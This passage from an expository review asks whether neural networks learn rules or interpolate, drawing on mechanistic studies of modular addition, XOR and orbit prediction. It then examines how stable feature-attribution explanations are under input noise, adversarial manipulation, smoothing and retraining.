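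Real networks may have a similar preference for simplicity. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than smaller networks do. If a network fits its data well and compresses well, mathematicians can put a limit on its error rate on new data. In one case, researchers proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. This is good evidence that a huge network can be simpler than its number of parameters suggests. It is weaker evidence that the network contains rules people could read, because a short compressed file can still mean nothing to a person. A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong function, since the cubic is simpler than $y=2x$ when simplicity is measured by squared coefficients.

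### Models that cannot fit their data exactly

The first step of Elton's argument, that large networks fit their training data exactly, is not true of all of them. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, because the dataset has about a million pictures and a thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks had fewer, and Belkin and colleagues placed these below the threshold for an exact fit.

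Language models are much further from an exact fit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models to measure how much they could store. They first used random strings, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. One recent model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much.

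When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then came to rely more on patterns that many passages share. Double descent began when the training data exceeded a model's capacity, so in these models it accompanied a move away from storing particular examples. A shared pattern need not be a rule, and a model could still average over a compressed memory of its examples. But Elton cannot infer such averaging from exact fit, because these models do not fit their training data exactly.

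### Inside or outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the convex-hull definition and reaches the opposite conclusion to Elton's. When inputs have many measurements, a new input almost never lies inside the hull. If a training set has 99 examples, a new example falls between the smallest and largest training values on any one measurement 98% of the time. With 100 independent measurements, it falls within the range on all of them only $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of the time. Even then it may lie outside the hull, which is smaller than the box that these ranges form.

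Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for $N$ training points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull approaches

$$1\ \text{ if } N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d},\qquad 0\ \text{ if } N<\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, the dividing line is about 11 trillion examples, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether networks interpolate in their internal representations instead of among the pixels. They used an ImageNet network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and checked how many test pictures lay inside the convex hull of about a million training pictures. With 10 numbers, 90% did, but this fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that today's networks almost always extrapolate and, because these networks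 perform well, that lying outside the hull does not indicate whether a prediction will be good.

This refutes the claim that networks succeed only because new inputs fall inside the hull. But an input can be outside the hull and still be very similar to the training inputs. Suppose the training set is 360 points around a circle, one for every degree. A new point on the circle at half a degree lies just outside their hull, because the straight line between its neighbours cuts inside the curve. If the input were the angle instead, the same point would lie between 0 and 1, inside the hull. So whether a network interpolates, in this sense, depends on how we describe its inputs.

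Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for a description with fewer dimensions. He trained small networks, each with 128 neurons in the layer just before its output, to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, on the activity of those neurons. Four to eight numbers were enough to reconstruct the activity without loss of accuracy. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull.

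With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification much better than being inside the hull did. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it were usually classified correctly. He concluded that these networks do interpolate, in a local sense.

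The result is a good reason to stop arguing about the hull, though it comes from small networks and simple pictures. It is less clear that it shows local averaging. An untidy 4 that looks like a 9 would be unlike most training examples, but it would also be hard for a network that followed a rule. The distances are also measured in the network's last hidden layer, and by that point the network has mostly recognised the image. An image may therefore land near others of its class because the network has recognised it, rather than being recognised because it lands near them.

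Other researchers apply the hull to whole training sets. In an experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), the colour of a digit predicted its label better than its shape did, but the link between colour and label was stronger in some training sets than in others. In the test set this link was reversed, which no mixture of the training sets would produce. A network trained to keep its error similar across the training sets, as well as low, ignored colour and coped with the reversal. Networks can therefore extrapolate in a sense that matters in practice, at least when the training rewards it and the data show what varies.

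### What remains of the premise

A network can fit its training data exactly whether or not it follows a rule, and whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data doesn't settle the question either. Only local averaging is direct evidence against rule-following, and only if the network does nothing else.

A network could use local averaging as its last step and still follow a rule. Suppose its early layers turn any whole number into the remainder after division by 2, and its last step copies the answer of the nearest training example. It would tell odd numbers from even ones perfectly, however large they were. The rule would be in the early layers, so someone who looked only at the last step would miss it. FaceNet also compares faces by distance after many layers have processed the pictures, and the way it makes that comparison doesn't show whether those layers follow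 rules.

A model can also follow a rule and fail to extrapolate, as the bracket-closing network did. The cubic is a short formula, but it isn't the one that produced the data, and its prediction of −186 at an input of 10 is absurd. The explanation "it doubles its input" would be wrong about this model by 0.11 at an input of 1.5 and by more than 200 at 10. Giving the cubic formula as the explanation would be just as short and would be exact for every input.

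Elton's warning therefore holds in a weaker form. Good predictions on familiar inputs are little evidence that a network follows the rule someone has in mind, because a local averager or a different rule might predict equally well there. This makes an untested explanation unreliable, but a short and true explanation may still exist. To find out whether a network has learned a rule, researchers need tasks with a known correct rule, test inputs far from the training data, and a way to examine the network's intermediate steps.

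## Experiments on whether networks learn rules

Clock arithmetic has a known correct rule, and a network that learns it can be small enough for researchers to work out nearly everything it does. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers, 0 to 112. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5.

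The network trained on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Let $w$ be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a 12-hour clock. To add $a$ and $b$, the network does the following:

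1. It converts the two numbers into the cosines and sines of the angles $wa$ and $wb$.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the school identities below.
3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give the sum of the two angles a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which puts it at 90°, the position of 3. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

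With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could change the result. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. On one circle, for example, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the next number up totals about −2.

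Hasson and colleagues had argued that a sine wave inside a network may be a by-product of the training data rather than the method the network uses. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network and measuring its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce.

| Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines | Loss rises by 3%; accuracy stays the same |
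| Remove any one of the five circles from its output | Loss rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the five circles from its output | Loss falls by 70% |
| Remove the circles' sines and cosines from its neurons' activity | Loss becomes worse than for random guessing |

These results are strong evidence that the network uses the circles. If they were a by-product, it could have managed without them.

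For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums instead of using this method. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the circles, even for sums it had already memorised, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy rose only when weight decay, which penalises large weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise. Training accuracy was already near 100% after memorisation, so it did not reveal the later change in method.

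The experiment does not test extrapolation to larger numbers, because the network has no symbols for numbers above 112. Explaining this one small network on one task also took a great deal of manual work.

### The same sums by another method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. A standard transformer added angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. A network redesigned to always give equal attention to both numbers also learned to add, but it used a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

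The Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 1 and 2, and both pairs add up to 3. Every answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The Clock method requires multiplying two inputs together, so the Pizza method suits a network that cannot easily do this.

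The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. On a clock with 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected a Pizza network with only one circle to fail when its inputs were a certain distance apart. When they removed the other circles, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances and was 32.8% overall. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4%, while the Clock network got every sum right.

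Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, or used methods that involved no circle. "It adds on a clock" correctly explains the behaviour of all these networks, but an explanation of one network's mechanism may be false of another. Elton was right that equally accurate networks can work differently, but the two that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely both followed rules.

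In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is less important than it looks. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem. To add 8 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, one can note that 17 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders is 5. McCracken and colleagues argue that each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and that only the right answer belongs to every group. They found this pattern in networks of several designs and depths. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

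Analysts can also miss a rule because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed to use sines and cosines of every frequency, which suggested a much less readable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $3^2=2$, $3^3=6$ and $3^5=5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and the answer is $3^5$, or 5. Once researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they could describe the network's activity simply. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that large networks have no short description just because nobody has found one.

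*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the rotation method outside language-style networks, in an image generator trained to do clock addition with pictures. Kamb and Ganguli had explained other image generators very well as averaging patches of their training pictures, so generators of this general kind can apparently learn either method, depending on the task.

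### An entry missing from the table

Clock addition could still count as a kind of interpolation, because once the numbers are on a circle, similar inputs have similar answers, and averaging nearby examples might also work fairly well. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) chose a rule for which averaging nearby examples must fail.

The network received a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and had to predict the next row. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called XOR, has only eight possible input patterns, and Gray never gave the network the correct output for one of them (for example, 111, whose output is 1).

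| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

The three closest patterns all have the wrong output. If a pattern that differs in one, two or three cells gets a vote of weight $w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$, then the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one are

$$3w_2-3w_1-w_3$$

This is never positive if closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. Gray proves similar results for common kernel methods and decision trees.

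The network could still learn the missing output indirectly. During training it predicted four rows, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value at a hidden position led to wrong values around it in later rows, and training did penalise those. Gray confirmed with a separate equation solver that two rows contain enough information to determine the missing output, even though no training example showed it.

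| Training length | Hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passes through the data | All eight, 10 runs each | 8 of 80 |
| 220 passes | The six that had always failed in the shorter training, 10 runs each | 47 of 60 |

A run counted as successful if the network was right at least 70% of the time where the hidden pattern occurred. All eight successes in the shorter training came when the hidden pattern was 010 or 101. Gray did not repeat those two patterns in the longer training, so the two rows cannot be combined into one success rate. Even with longer training, the network succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs when the hidden pattern was 000 and 4 of 10 when it was 111, though it succeeded in every run for the other four patterns.

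Because the missing output is either 0 or 1, a network might get it right by luck. Gray's comparison runs make luck an unlikely explanation. In these runs, Gray used a related rule with 32 patterns and hid eight of them. Networks that predicted several rows succeeded in all 10 runs, while networks that predicted only one row, and so had no indirect evidence, never did. When Gray hid half of the patterns, even the networks that predicted several rows always failed.

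During training on the XOR task, a network's accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, until it was right on about 85% of the other cells. Its accuracy then rose sharply. Before the rise, it was making the same mistake a similarity-based method would make. A network can therefore begin by behaving like an interpolator and later switch to a rule, and a researcher who stopped training early would see only the interpolation.

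To look for the rule inside two fully successful networks, Gray also fitted a formula with eight coefficients to their outputs and found the terms expected for XOR. This adds little evidence, because eight coefficients can reproduce any outputs for eight patterns. The better evidence for a mechanism is that a simple readout could not detect the XOR value after the first layer but detected it 98% of the time after the second. Gray claims only that these networks compute XOR, not that they use one particular circuit.

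In another experiment, an answer was much harder to guess. The network received five whole numbers linked by two unknown operations, such as AND followed by a shift of binary digits. It had to identify the operations and apply them to a new number. Training included 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, and the test used the remaining pair. Across all 49 choices of missing pair, the network averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method. But it scored 88–94% on the pairs it had seen, so it had only partly learned to combine operations. It also did much worse when Gray trained it to name the operations without writing out the intermediate steps.

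These experiments refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate between the inputs they receive. They do not show how often large language models do more than interpolate. Gray also accepts that someone could design a representation in which the missing XOR output lies between its neighbours, but they would have to know that output already.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of their positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

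Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, this time to output the force. If it already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples to learn this. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's forces for each of five random samples of solar systems.

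The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In the formula for one sample, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this test was hard because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, even though doubling its mass doubles the force on it. The network may therefore have learned little about planets' masses from their positions. That could explain why its formulas got the masses wrong, but not why they lacked the $1/r^2$ factor.

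Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and about 90% or more of the moves the networks predicted were legal. When they trained one of the networks further to output the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

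An explanation that the orbit network "follows Newton's law" would therefore match the network's predicted positions almost exactly but its predicted forces very poorly. But the test measures how the network adapts to a new task, not how it originally predicted orbits. It could have predicted them using a rule that does not involve force, such as Johannes Kepler's earlier rule that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus.

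### When the network finds the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. They made three changes:

- Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any others, and even afterwards the network had only a rough map of space. A network that cannot judge distance cannot calculate a force that depends on it. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
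- With ordinary numbers, small errors build up as the network predicts one position after another, and the planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions in the training sequences, so that the network learned to cope with errors.
- They varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

Two earlier positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, with the sun at the origin, a planet's next position is approximately

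$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{before}}-\frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{r^3}\,\vec r_{\text{now}}$$

Here $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, $GM$ is 1 and $\Delta t$ is 0.2, so the pull on a planet at distance 1 moves it 0.04 towards the sun in each step. A network given a hundred positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

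Liu and colleagues tested which method the networks used by trying to recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. The table gives the $R^2$ for each.

| Positions the network sees | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that saw more positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Someone who picked the most accurate network would therefore get one that had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. Both are rules, but only Newton's would help with a new problem, such as calculating the force on a rocket.

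The evidence is weaker than for clock addition. A linear formula can show that the force is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. With only two positions, the force is hard to avoid, because it is what remains after subtracting straight-line motion from a correct prediction. The task was also easier because every sun had the same mass. The researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Their result shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force when researchers set the right conditions, but not that it would do so on its own.

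### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers disagree about whether they learn a rule for it. In a 2024 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded instead that language models add using trigonometry, much as the small clock networks do.

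The two accounts may be compatible. Suppose one rule of thumb places 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, and another gives a last digit of 5. Neither is enough to find the answer alone, but only 95 fits both. Claude computes this sum in a similar way, using one path to estimate the total and a parallel path to find the last digit. Adding last digits is clock arithmetic with ten numbers, so a network could use rotation for that part and a rough estimate for the rest.

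Whether a short explanation can be complete depends on how many such rules a model needs and what they cover. If two rules are enough for any pair of two-digit numbers, an explanation can state both. If the model has hundreds, each covering a small range of numbers, a short explanation will leave most of them out, and the model may fail on inputs that none of them covers.

### Rules and exceptions in one network

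Some of what a model has to learn follows no rule. English speakers can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but they have to memorise "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when one learner can both learn a rule and memorise the exceptions.

In their model, a rule assigns training examples to one of two classes according to whether a weighted sum of their inputs is positive or negative. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples are "facts", which get a random class instead. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, about 10% of the examples contradict the rule, because about half of the random classes match it by chance. The training data does not mark which examples are facts. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the class of every fact in the training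 data.

Farné and colleagues found that a learner with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and memorise facts, but that these aims often compete. A heavier penalty on large weights can improve the learner's grasp of the rule while making it forget facts. Kernel machines can combine the best possible performance on new inputs with perfect memory only under some measures of similarity. In a version of the task with CIFAR-10 photographs, the conflict persisted for kernel machines with a fixed measure of similarity, but was much smaller for deep networks, which learn their own features. Because the mathematics covers only simple learners, it shows that rules and memorised facts can coexist in one model, but not how a language model combines them.

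For example, a lender's model might have memorised the unusual outcomes of a few past customers. The explanation "it compares debts with income" could describe its decisions about nearly all new applicants but be wrong about those customers. Testing the explanation on new applicants would not reveal these exceptions.

The variety of the training data can determine whether a network memorises or generalises. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to continue random sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of sources, each with its own table of how likely every symbol was to follow every other. To continue a sequence, a network can memorise these tables, work out which source the sequence came from and look up the probabilities, or it can count which symbols have followed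 the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for a source it has never encountered.

The networks memorised the tables when there were few sources and learned to count when there were very many. With an intermediate number, they first learned to count and then switched to memorising as training continued, the reverse of what happened in the clock network. Gibson and colleagues cut the connections inside the networks one at a time and found a different circuit for each method. The second layer finds earlier appearances of the current symbol to count, and combines information from the whole sequence to recognise a source. If a network switches methods, a mechanistic explanation that is accurate halfway through training could therefore be false by the end.

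### A proof that was not in the training data

Researchers have explained only small networks this thoroughly, while the most impressive extrapolation comes from systems far too large to explain in the same way. Elton had expected that deep learning would never manage some kinds of extrapolation. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

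Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he found with Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

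Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. The claim that networks cannot extrapolate is therefore false if it is about what AI systems can produce. But the proof does not show what kind of computation produced it. Claude might have applied general rules of reasoning throughout. It might also have relied largely on interpolation, proposing many steps that resembled steps in known proofs and keeping the ones that worked. The Lean checks cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they cover only the finished proof. To find out, researchers would have to trace Claude's internal activity while it worked on the problem, as they did when it added 36 and 59.

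## Whether explanations stay the same under noise, retraining and a change of method

Tracing a network's internal activity takes a lot of work, so most people who want an explanation settle for a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's influence on the prediction. They rarely know what the right scores are, but they can check whether the scores stay the same. When researchers slightly altered inputs, retrained networks or switched methods, the scores often changed even though the predictions barely did. Whether this makes the scores unreliable depends on why they changed.

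### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They made changes too slight for a person to notice, chosen to alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the network's label. In a photograph of a truck, the area highlighted by the explanation moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

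Random noise also changed which pixels scored highest. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the same small amount. For each of three attribution methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so the noise would mislead someone who relied on exact pixels more than someone who glanced at the whole map.

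Explanations by training example were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues used influence functions to find which training pictures most affected how a network classified pictures of roses and sunflowers. When they altered a test picture too slightly to see, only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five, on average. For one sunflower, the most influential pictures changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident in classifying it as a sunflower.

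Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure this. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, they search nearby inputs $x'$ for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

This is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an alteration that lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. They argue that an explanation of one input should also hold for similar inputs, because otherwise people cannot use it to predict anything.

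### A faithful explanation that has to change

That argument runs into trouble when the model itself varies quickly. Take the function

$$f(x)=\frac{\sin(20x)}{20},\qquad f'(x)=\cos(20x)$$

The output never exceeds 0.05 in size. It is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x\approx0.157$, but the slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. A gradient explanation is therefore that raising $x$ raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Both are true, so an explanation that gave the same slope at both points would be wrong about at least one of them.

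The gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the maps to the network, not the method.

Instability is also poor evidence that a network interpolates. The sine function is a short rule with an unstable slope. The earlier model that joins stored squares has no rule for squaring, yet its slope changes only slightly from one segment to the next.

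Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can go. They picked a target map in advance, such as the map for a photograph of a cat, and then adjusted a photograph of a dog to minimise

$$\lVert h(x')-h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output, $x$ is the original photograph and $x'$ is the altered one. The first term moves the explanation closer to the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. The attack worked on six attribution methods, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. In one case the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated".

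They trace the problem to curvature. A walker who follows a contour line round a hill stays at the same height, but the uphill direction keeps turning, and it turns fastest where the contour bends most sharply. The gradient is the uphill direction of the network's output. For inputs with the same output, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most

$$|\lambda_{\max}|\times\text{distance travelled along the contour}$$

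where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs and then rises in a straight line. Each ReLU puts kinks in the contours, and at a kink the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

Small changes to a picture can have a larger effect when it has more pixels. Suppose a model's output depends on a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, where every weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, so that their squares add up to 1. If an attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum moves 388 times as far as any single value. Ghorbani and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why high-dimensional inputs are so fragile, and they found the small CIFAR-10 pictures harder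 to attack than those from ImageNet.

### What smoothing gains and gives up

SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less computation, which replaces each kink in the network with a smooth curve before computing the explanation. In their tests, both remedies largely recovered the original map from a manipulated picture. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target it directly, but the attack is much less effective. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that there is a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's scores can change as the input changes, and that doubling the spread of the noise halves this limit.

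The sine function shows the price. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average slope is

$$e^{-200\sigma^2}\cos(20x)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, the smoothed slope stays between −0.135 and 0.135. It is much more stable than the true slope, but at $x=0$ it is 0.135, while the true slope is 1. The smoothed slope is the exact slope of a different function, the average of $f$ over a neighbourhood.

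The smoothed function may be the one a user cares about. For example, $f(x)=0.1x+\sin(20x)/20$ combines a gentle trend with a rapid oscillation. At $x=0$ the true slope is 1.1, while the smoothed slope with $\sigma=0.2$ is 0.1. If $x$ rises from 0 to 10, the output rises by 0.96. The smoothed slope predicts a rise of 1, and the true slope predicts 11. But if $x$ rises only to 0.01, the true slope is almost right and the smoothed slope is far too small.

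So smoothing suits people who want to know about larger changes to the input, provided the noise covers changes they care about. A heavily noised photograph may resemble nothing the network will ever receive, and the average would describe the network's behaviour on irrelevant inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also think the choice depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every quirk that affected the output, while a scientist who wants to learn about the world needs the patterns that hold across similar inputs.

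### Noise in the method itself

LIME and most versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so their scores for the same model and input can differ between runs because of estimation error alone.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how many of the top-ranked features keep their order despite these errors. They run a method many times and compare the range of scores each feature receives. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose score ranges are all clearly separate. Suppose a method ranks debt, income, age and postcode in that order. If only the ranges for age and postcode overlap, $k$ is 3, and a lender should not claim that age mattered more than postcode.

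Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 predictions from four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every prediction in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of predictions in the other two. Users can use the measure to decide how many features to read, but not to check whether the scores describe the model accurately.

A second measure from 2026 is harder to interpret. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of texts with the same label, such as two negative film reviews, and repeat the test with paraphrased texts. But good explanations of two negative reviews could well differ, since one reviewer may complain about the plot and the other about the acting. Sakib and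 colleagues accept that their score also reflects noise from SHAP.

### Retraining the network

Many different models can be equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon effect. Rudin found this encouraging, but it is a problem for post-hoc explanations because a hospital that retrains its network may get a different explanation even if the accuracy stays the same.

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, compared explanations of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The disease shrinks grey matter, so for each network they searched for the smallest area where artificially restoring grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. They then compared how these areas were distributed across 120 brain regions, on a scale from 0 (no region in common) to 1 (the same distribution).

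| Areas compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One network, the same patient scanned at different times | 0.94 |
| One network, different patients | 0.80 |
| Networks trained on the same scans from different random starting weights | 0.69 |
| Networks trained on different selections of scans | 0.65 |

The networks trained on different selections were 86% to 90% accurate on new patients. Yet restarting the training changed the explanation more than switching to another patient did. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the retraining figures come from areas fitted to whole groups of patients, while the patient figures come from single scans.

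A further test suggests that the explanations changed because the networks relied on different areas. When Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues restored the area chosen for one network, that network's confidence that the scans showed Alzheimer's fell almost to zero, but a retrained network's confidence was still 0.82 on average. Networks trained on different selections all relied partly on the hippocampus or the tissue next to it, which the disease is known to damage, so the explanations were not arbitrary. But a doctor could not treat one network's map as a map of the disease. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suspect that they had too few patients for the networks to settle on the same features.

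Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, propose two measures of this instability. They train several networks on different parts of a dataset and check whether the explanations agree when the networks classify an image correctly. They also check whether the explanations differ when one network is right and another is wrong. A method that always highlighted the top-left pixel would pass the first check and fail the second. Networks whose output could never change faster than their input did better on both measures than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, so engineers can reduce this instability by designing networks differently.

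### Two features that carry the same information

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), the instability becomes a theorem. It concerns features that are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, and rankings of how much each feature matters to a model overall. Caraker and colleagues define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
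- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
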